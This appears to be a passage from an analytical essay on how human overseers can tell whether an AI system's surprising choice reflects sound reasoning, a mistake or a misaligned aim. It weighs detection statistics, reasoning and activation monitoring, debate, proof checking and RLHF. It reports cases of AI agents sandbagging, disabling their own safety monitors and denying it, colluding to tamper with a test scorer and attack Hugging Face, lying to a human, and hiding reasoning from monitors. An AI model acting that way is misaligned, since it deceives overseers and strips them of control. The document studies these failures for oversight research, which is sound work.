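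Behaviour can mislead people like this without any intention to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that have evolved to look like crops. Farmers pull up the weeds they recognise, so those that resemble the crop survive. Similarly, if developers remove every system that behaves suspiciously, some of those that remain may be misaligned systems that don't look suspicious.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to signs that they are being tested. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test and had information that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that the situation seemed like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted correct ones. The model behaved well in the end, but the evaluators learned little about what it would have done if it hadn't suspected that its ethics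 were being tested.

### Suspicion and the ability to spot harm

An overseer who catches a system in an error may start rejecting more of its surprising actions. This will stop more harmful ones, but she may be no better at recognising them. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It separates an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell bad outputs from good ones, from her response bias, which is how ready she is to call an output bad. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

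Suppose each action gives the overseer an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful actions look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and she rejects anything that looks worse than some cutoff. If her impressions of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, her sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

sensitivity = *z*(share of harmful actions rejected) − *z*(share of good actions rejected)

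The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Moving the cutoff changes her response bias but not her sensitivity.

An overseer reviews 1,000 surprising actions, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are good. If she rejects 80% of the harmful actions and 30% of the good ones, she stops 16 harmful actions and wrongly rejects 294 good ones. Her sensitivity is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. The table shows what happens if she becomes more trusting or more suspicious, and what she could achieve with a sensitivity of 2.

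| | Harmful actions stopped (of 20) | Good actions wrongly rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| More trusting, same sensitivity | 12 | 130 |
| Original overseer | 16 | 294 |
| More suspicious, same sensitivity | 18 | 457 |
| Better sensitivity | 18 | about 230 |

By becoming more suspicious, she stops two more harmful actions but wrongly rejects 163 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if letting one harmful action through does more than about 81 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This could be true if the action might kill someone, but probably not if it might waste an afternoon. With better sensitivity, she would stop the same 18 harmful actions and reject fewer good ones than she did originally.

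An overseer has more reason to become suspicious after an error if it shows that harmful actions are more common than she thought. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 actions are harmful instead of 20. The same change in her cutoff would then stop 20 more harmful actions and wrongly reject about 133 more good ones, or fewer than seven for each harmful action stopped. So after an error, she should ask whether it is evidence that further harm is more likely, not just how much it shook her confidence.

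Participants in Dietvorst's experiments became less willing to use a model after seeing it err, but this doesn't show that they got better at spotting its bad forecasts. Seeing an error can help people tell good outputs from bad ones if it teaches them what kind of mistake to look for. For example, an overseer who learns that a system confuses two similar drugs can check prescriptions for those drugs and not the others.

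The doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward had rejection rates close to those of the original overseer, but most clinicians would find the unsafe treatments they saw inappropriate. If a misaligned system chose harmful actions that looked ordinary, the same doctors would be worse at detecting them, and lowering their cutoff for rejecting a treatment would mostly block good treatments.

Sensitivity therefore depends on the situation as well as the person. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly write that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. At its most demanding, they say, effective oversight means stopping wrong outputs while trusting a system that works well. An overseer can't do this just by becoming more suspicious or more trusting.

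The overseer also needs to understand the situation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list this as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with the power to intervene, self-control and suitable intentions. They note the irony that developers often build AI to outperform human experts, then have those same experts oversee it. When an AI makes a surprising but correct choice, the overseer usually has the power to intervene but doesn't understand why she shouldn't.

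### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says both agents were doing routine coding work. They considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent had been told not to send messages during a search, and treated this as a reason to suppress security alerts. The other removed a monitor and then told the user that it hadn't.

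OpenAI said its agents might have disabled their safety monitors through "benign" over-persistence in their tasks, but that it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. So even the developer, which could examine its own agents, could not tell whether the cause was a mistake or a wrong aim.

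Weakening a monitor is some evidence of a wrong aim, because it helps a system that wants to avoid detection. But an agent that misreads its instructions will sometimes weaken a monitor too, just as it might remove some other part of a program. Researchers could compare how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove things that are equally in the way of their task but unrelated to oversight. If agents removed monitors much more often, over-persistence would be a poor explanation. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, but a count of these cases would be weak evidence about the agents' aims without such a comparison.

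The false denial makes the second case more worrying. How much more depends on how often agents wrongly describe their own work when they have nothing to hide. The denial could be another mistake if they often do so, but it is strong evidence of something worse than a mistake if they seldom do so except when they have weakened a safeguard. ABC News says that OpenAI is developing evaluations to test whether its models tend to evade monitoring, which could help settle the question.

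An overseer can act before knowing whether an agent weakened its monitoring because it misread its instructions or because it tends to evade monitoring. Neither explanation makes it acceptable for the agent to do this without permission, so OpenAI can immediately make monitors harder to disable, as it says it is doing. The explanation matters more for deciding what else to do. Clearer instructions might prevent a misreading, but they wouldn't remove a tendency to evade monitoring, and might only lead the agent to evade it less visibly.

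### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anyone who knew only this might have guessed that the agents wanted to steal data, do damage or escape human control.

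For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI risks. The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked.

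In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials. The agents also tried to hide their cheating because they had mistakenly concluded that the scorer would fail them if it was obvious. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

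All three explanations of a surprise therefore apply to some part of the incident. The agents had the wrong aim, since OpenAI wanted to measure their skills and they were trying to get a passing score by any means. They were also mistaken about how the scorer worked, so they put a lot of effort into dealing with a check that didn't exist. And they reasoned and cooperated well enough to attack another company. The incident was a case of specification gaming, like the boat in the lagoon, but this one had victims outside the test.

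An observer who concluded from the attack that the agents were hostile would have been right that they were misaligned but probably wrong about what most of them were trying to do. The difference affects how developers should respond, because a system trying to get a high score may behave well where there is no score to gain, whereas one trying to harm people would be dangerous in many more situations. But the agents still attacked Hugging Face despite their narrower aim, and a system that will break into another company's computers to pass a test could do great harm in pursuit of other trivial goals.

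These conclusions about motives rest on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, but OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. The findings are good evidence of what the agents wrote about their reasons that week, but weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

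### Reading intent into odd behaviour

Sceptics warn that people are too quick to see intentions in machines. Sienicki and Sienicki make a version of this point, although they take the risk of catastrophe seriously. They write that people are tempted to describe a system in terms of desire, ambition, fear or resentment when it plans, negotiates or works through a task in several steps. Such descriptions can distract from what caused the behaviour, such as a badly chosen objective or a missing safeguard.

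A well-known case from 2023 supports the warning. During a safety evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Media reports presented this as an AI spontaneously hiring a person and inventing a cover story, but the model was much less independent than that implies. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and passed on the messages, because GPT-4 could not browse the web itself.

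The researchers did not suggest the lie to GPT-4, which wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The sceptical reading goes too far if it includes the researchers' help but leaves out the model's deception.

People can misread good intentions into a system's behaviour as easily as bad ones. In one game of Diplomacy, the AI program Diplodocus moved into the expert Zijlstra's territory, which players often treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units with moves that had no tactical purpose, and he took this as a sign that it wanted to work with him. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. The attack was legitimate in a game about shifting alliances, but Zijlstra had inferred a friendly aim from the friendly moves of a program that was trying to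 win throughout.

The sceptics are therefore right to warn against inferring hostility from odd behaviour, but such behaviour can still be harmful. The CoastRunners agent crashed into other boats without any hostility towards them. Whether a system has anything like a human motive matters less to an overseer than what its behaviour tends to cause and whether it would do the same when the stakes were higher.

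## What other evidence separates good reasoning from a wrong aim?

Overseers can often rule out a mistake but rarely a wrong aim. A proof can show that a surprising answer is right, whoever produced it, without showing why the system produced it. Evidence about aims has to come from other sources, such as the system's written reasoning, its internal activity or its behaviour when circumstances change. These can expose a wrong aim, but finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the aim is right.

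A surprising choice may come from better reasoning, a mistake or a wrong aim. The last two should worry an overseer, and the table shows how far each kind of evidence can rule them out.

| Evidence | Can it rule out a mistake? | Can it rule out a wrong aim? |
|---|---|---|
| A result that anyone can check | Yes, for the exact claim checked | No |
| Human judgement with AI help | Sometimes, if people can follow the decisive point | No, but it can expose a harmful proposal |
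| Written reasoning and internal activity | Rarely, but it can show where a mistake came from | No, but it can reveal one |
| Behaviour across many cases | Yes, if the mistake was a one-off | Only particular aims, in conditions like those tested |

### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026, an AI system helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Some of these maps are locally invertible, meaning that two different inputs close together never give the same output. The conjecture was that such a map never gives the same output for any two different inputs, however far apart they are.

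Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on July 20. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The map turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
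- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

You can check by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The map is also locally invertible, because a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere and so is never zero. Calculating the determinant by hand is tedious, but a computer can do it easily.

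The mathematician Terence Tao calls this an "extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. Finding the map was much harder. About 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out, but a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

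Mathematicians only later worked out why the map works. Tao starts from the fact that a typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors. There are therefore three ways to split it into one linear factor and one quadratic, so three different inputs give the same product. The map is still locally invertible because a small change to the factors doesn't mix up their roots. The hard part is fitting this into ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why that is possible. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. They can explain which terms appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients.

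People could therefore be certain the answer was right before they understood it. The commentators on move 37 had no such check, so they had to wait for the result of the game and, later, for stronger programs to judge the move.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Few results are this quick to verify. In mathematics, no researcher can personally check every result, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a program introduced in 2013, reduces the problem. Someone rewrites a proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on how persuasive the writing is.

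OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026 shows what can go wrong without such a check. An internal model had produced the results, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and one only to correct a citation.

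Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. This is only slight evidence that manuscripts with code are more reliable, because a single error led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

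But Lean checks only the theorem someone has written in code, which may not be the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. Accidentally writing an easier theorem is more dangerous, because someone may prove it.

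People can also misread what the code covers. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript is meant to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a narrower result, Corollary 5.4.

Someone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean" therefore still has to read the statement and run the code, and either can be hard. The company Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, and a mathematician needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to read the statement of that theorem. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to finish. Reading the statement and running the code is still far less work than following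 every step of the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to be as good at mathematics as the system.

### Why most decisions have no such check

A mathematical claim has an exact meaning, and a proof settles it for good. A doctor who follows an AI's surprising advice about a treatment sees what happened to the patient, but not what would have happened under the usual treatment. Finding that out takes a trial with many patients, and even then the result is an average that may not apply to the next patient. A business plan may take ten years to succeed or fail, and the owners may disagree about what counts as success.

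Changes to a large computer system are an intermediate case. Engineers can run thousands of tests in an hour, but they can test only the situations they have thought of. If an AI removes a safeguard that is needed only once a year, every test may still pass.

Overseers can often check parts of a decision, though. A doctor can confirm that the AI has the right patient, has calculated the dose correctly and has not overlooked another drug the patient takes. These checks rule out several kinds of mistake, so the doctor only has to judge whether the treatment is a good idea.

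A computer could check the whole decision only if someone wrote down exactly what a good outcome is. The developers of the CoastRunners agent tried to do this with a score, and the agent maximised the score without racing.

### Why a correct answer does not reveal the aim

If a company gives more access to useful systems, a misaligned AI that wants control of the company's computers has good reason to produce correct proofs. If aligned and misaligned systems are equally likely to get a theorem right, a correct proof doesn't change the odds that the system is misaligned.

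A system's aim matters little if people want only a theorem from it. The map that disproved the Jacobian conjecture would be just as good a counterexample if a hostile system had found it. But people usually receive more than the result. Xena reports running Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete all the user's files. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the program containing it is safe to run.

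A failed check doesn't reveal the aim either. A sign error is probably a mistake, but a system that wanted to mislead people could make one deliberately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. It is a mistake if an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance, but misalignment if an AI gives confident answers that survive people's scrutiny and that it knows are false. An AI that believed those false answers could give exactly the same ones.

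### Using AI to help judge AI

When people can't check a result directly, another AI may be able to help them judge it. Shah and colleagues expect supervising AI systems to get harder as the systems' lead over people grows, and harder still when the systems work very fast and in large numbers. Their plan therefore starts with amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge an output as well as if they understood all the reasons behind it.

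One way to do this is debate, in which one AI defends a proposal, another attacks it, and a person decides who is right. Imagine that an AI advises a manager to sign a 200-page supply contract:

1. A second AI points out that clause 87 lets the supplier raise prices after a "market disruption", which an appendix defines so broadly that almost any month would count.
2. The first AI replies that clause 112 limits price rises to 5% a year.
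3. The second AI answers that clause 112 applies only to the first year.
4. The manager reads the two clauses and the definition, and finds that the second AI is right.

She could not have found the problem in the time she had, but she can recognise it once someone shows it to her. If each AI is rewarded for winning, the second AI has a reason to look for real flaws, and the first has a reason to answer false accusations. Similarly, a critic could challenge a strange Go move by showing the reply that refutes it.

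Debate works less well when the decisive point is too big for a person to judge. If the contract is bad because of how 40 clauses interact, no single clause will reveal it. A sound Go move may depend on thousands of possible continuations, so its defender can't prove it is sound by showing a few of them. The critic must also be good enough to find the flaw and willing to report it. A critic that is a copy of the model it is criticizing may have the same blind spots or wrong aim.

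A critic can also make decisions worse if people just obey it. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the system made 30 surprising choices, of which 25 were correct and 5 were wrong, and accepting them all gave 90 right answers. Suppose a critic objects to 4 of the 5 wrong choices and 5 of the 25 correct ones. An overseer who rejects every choice the critic objects to fixes 4 errors but creates 5, which leaves 89 right answers. If she instead examines the objections and upholds 3 of the 4 good ones and 1 of the 5 bad ones, she gets 92. The critic helps in this case because she can tell a good objection from a bad one, even though she could not have judged the original choice.

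Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people can do this. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues showed people human-written arguments for a right answer and a wrong one, followed by counterarguments. People did about as well without the arguments and counterarguments.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who couldn't read it. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For judges that were weaker language models, the figures were 76% and 48%. But these judges lacked information rather than ability, and they could see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Someone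 overseeing a better reasoner may have all the facts and still be unable to follow the argument.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

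The models in the two 2024 experiments were much weaker than today's. A modern critic would probably find more flaws, but a modern system could also defend a bad proposal more persuasively.

When a critic finds a real flaw in an AI's choice, the overseer knows that the choice was not simply better reasoning, but she doesn't know whether the AI made a mistake or had a wrong aim. The first AI might have missed the clause about market disruption, or it might have been favouring the supplier. To find out which, she would need evidence from outside the contract.

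### What a system writes about its reasons

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators relied on this written reasoning to work out why agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Written reasoning is most informative when a system can't do the task without it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25*, a research round-up, describes a finding that monitoring this reasoning works when models must "think out loud". A model that needs 20 written steps to plan an attack must write out most of the plan. If a model can choose an action without writing anything down, the reasons it gives may have little to do with its choice.

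In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had led the model to it.

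Newer models may be harder to monitor. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could become less effective as it develops.

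How much can an overseer learn from reading a system's reasoning? Suppose, as before, that 2% of systems are misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned system writes down its real motive 25% of the time, and that an aligned one writes something that looks equally bad 0.5% of the time.

| What the overseer reads | Chance that the system is misaligned |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| Something incriminating | about 50% |
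| Nothing incriminating | 1.5% |

An incriminating passage in a system's written reasoning is strong evidence of a wrong aim, but a clean passage is only weak evidence against one. Many clean passages would be stronger evidence only if each gave the system a new chance to reveal its aim, because a misaligned system that never writes down its motive would produce a clean passage every time.

### Reading a model's internal activity

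Researchers can also examine a language model's internal state, which at each point in a text is a long list of numbers called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to translate activations into ordinary language. It uses two more models, which start as copies of the one being studied. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

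They score the reconstruction as follows:

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activation every time scores 0. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions miss a substantial part of the information in the activations. The score also measures only how well a description helps the second model reconstruct the activations, not whether the description is true.

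The researchers therefore tested whether the descriptions match what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it already planned to end the next with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and pushed the model's internal state in the direction of the difference between them. The model then tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

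The same method helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The faulty data explained the odd replies without any need to suppose that the model had a hidden aim.

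The descriptions can also reveal things that a model doesn't write down. During tests before the release of Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. No one can observe a model's suspicions directly, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions indicated suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones. They did, and they did so less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

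Individual descriptions are often wrong in their details. For example, when the text is about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text. An overseer who picked out one alarming sentence could easily accuse an aligned system of something that was never part of its reasoning.

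In the most direct test of whether the method can find a wrong aim, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the descriptions were better at finding the root cause than agents using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data. Because the model was misaligned by design, the test doesn't settle the harder question of what an overseer should conclude when a search finds nothing.

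Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that it can "*demonstrate* misalignment", but says "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). To rule out a wrong aim, researchers would need a nearly complete account of how a model makes decisions, and the leading teams no longer make that their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, and Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

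Developers can also spoil this kind of evidence by training on it. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using their monitors in training.

### Changing the circumstances

An overseer can also learn about a system's aim by finding situations where a good aim and a bad one would lead to different choices. For example, after the AI ordered ten times as many umbrellas as usual, the owner could have it work out the order again from scratch, and then once more with a forecast of dry weather.

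| Reason for the order of 500 | Order when it starts again | Order with a dry forecast |
|---|---|---|
| It saw signs of a wet month | About 500 | 50 or fewer |
| It misplaced a decimal point once | About 50 | 50 or fewer |
| Its aim is never to run out | About 500 | Still about 500 |

Starting again separates a one-off mistake from the other two explanations, and the dry forecast then separates good reasoning from a wrong aim. The owner doesn't have to be better than the AI at predicting umbrella sales to use these tests. She only needs to know which way the order should move when the weather changes. But the tests won't identify every mistake. If the AI always orders boxes of ten when it means single umbrellas, its orders will stay too large, and she might wrongly conclude that its aim is bad.

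The same approach would have exposed the wrong aim of the boat that circled in a lagoon. If the developers had removed the three targets, an agent aiming to win the race would have kept racing, while one aiming for points would have looked for them elsewhere.

The owner can rule out only the aims she thinks of testing. The AI might pass both umbrella tests and still favour a particular supplier, which she would discover only by changing the suppliers' prices. Even many successful tests don't rule out rare failures. If a system's odd choices serve the stated goal in all 300 of a varied set of cases, she can be about 95% confident that such choices fail less than 1% of the time (roughly 3 ÷ 300). This applies only to cases like the ones she tested.

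A system that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, another research round-up, describes a study in which models trained on text about how evaluations work got safer scores on benchmarks. Training on text about monitors also led models to evade them. The round-up also reports that researchers measure misbehaviour more accurately by replaying real conversations or simulating a system's everyday use. Such tests are harder to tell from ordinary work and cover the situations a system meets most often.

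They are less informative about situations that have not come up yet. An AI may never have had the chance to copy itself to another computer or move a large sum of money unobserved, and nobody can safely give it a real chance to test it. Shah and colleagues therefore add a second line of defence that doesn't depend on knowing the AI's aim. They treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy, and limit what it can reach while monitoring what it does.

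## What does training on human approval do to surprising choices?

Training on human approval makes a system less likely to surprise the people who rate it, even when the surprising choice would have been correct. It can also make wrong answers more convincing. Some researchers propose rewarding a system only for steps whose value an overseer can foresee, knowing that this gives up some correct surprises. The restriction guards against harmful plans that nobody would have recognised, but it would probably also have stopped AlphaGo from learning move 37.

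### How ratings become a reward

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three stages:

1. People rate the model's answers, usually by picking the better of two.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the first model by trial and error so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

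When people compare pairs of answers, the reward model usually learns scores that fit this formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If raters prefer A 73% of the time, A's score ends up one point higher than B's. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so raters' mistakes affect the scores as much as their sound judgements.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training directly increases only predicted approval.

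### Learning to do what people expect

Suppose the overseer in the earlier example of 100 decisions approves an answer only when it matches her own. The system can then earn full approval by copying her. If it did, it would get 70 decisions right instead of 90, because training would have removed 25 correct surprises along with 5 errors.

Most raters are less strict, but training can turn a slight preference into a very strong one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best the model can then do is to change the odds of giving one answer rather than another as follows:

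new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ *β*)

A larger *β* means a stronger penalty. Suppose that before training, the model gives a surprising, correct answer five times as often as the expected, wrong one. Raters approve of the surprising answer 45% of the time and the expected one 55% of the time, and the reward is the approval rate. With *β* = 0.05, training lowers the odds of the correct answer from 5 to about 0.7, so the model gives it 40% of the time. With *β* = 0.01, the model gives it about once in 4,400 answers. An overseer with the same mild preference who reviewed answers one by one would still accept 45% of the surprising ones.

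The kitchen players and intensive-care doctors described earlier rejected some good advice, which makes this kind of rater error plausible. But nobody trained a system on their reactions, so the experiments don't show how much such errors harm real systems.

### Learning to look right

Raters can also reward wrong answers that look good. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how a model can learn to get high scores from the reward model or human evaluators instead of pursuing the task's real goal.

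Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real evaluators. One model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The researchers rewarded this model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

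| Change after training | Stories, reward model made for the task | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' answers more correct. After training, the story model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that evaluators wrote, including one that passed only 27% of the full set of tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless.

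In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this experiment. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them probably no longer contained the answer. The reward model also received none of the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the answer was right.

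They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut about a third of the problems short. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. But they are still relevant when raters can't check an answer, as often happens when a system knows more than they do. Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic for this reason. The corrected experiment suggests that training on approval can make a model more accurate if its judge has the evidence to recognise a right answer.

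Systems can also learn to exploit rewards that don't come from human raters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on multi-step tasks that require tools. The model trained with more reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the tasks substantially more often. Such exploits are especially hard to catch when each step looks harmless but the plan as a whole is bad.

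### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this even when the overseer can't recognise a bad plan. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is "myopic" because it ignores what an action leads to later, and the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead when judging the action.

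Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises:

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected value of (*γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …)

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's judgement:

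*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

The immediate reward is *r*ᴵ, and *r*ᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces each step only if it brings immediate reward or the overseer expects it to help.

For example, suppose a system writes ten tests for a program that sorts lists, then writes the program. An overseer checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover enough cases. The system could write ten varied tests, or repeat one test ten times, using a list already in order. A program that returns the list unchanged would pass all ten of the repeated tests.

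Say that correct tests earn 0.1, and that the program earns the share of tests it passes, which is 80% if they are varied.

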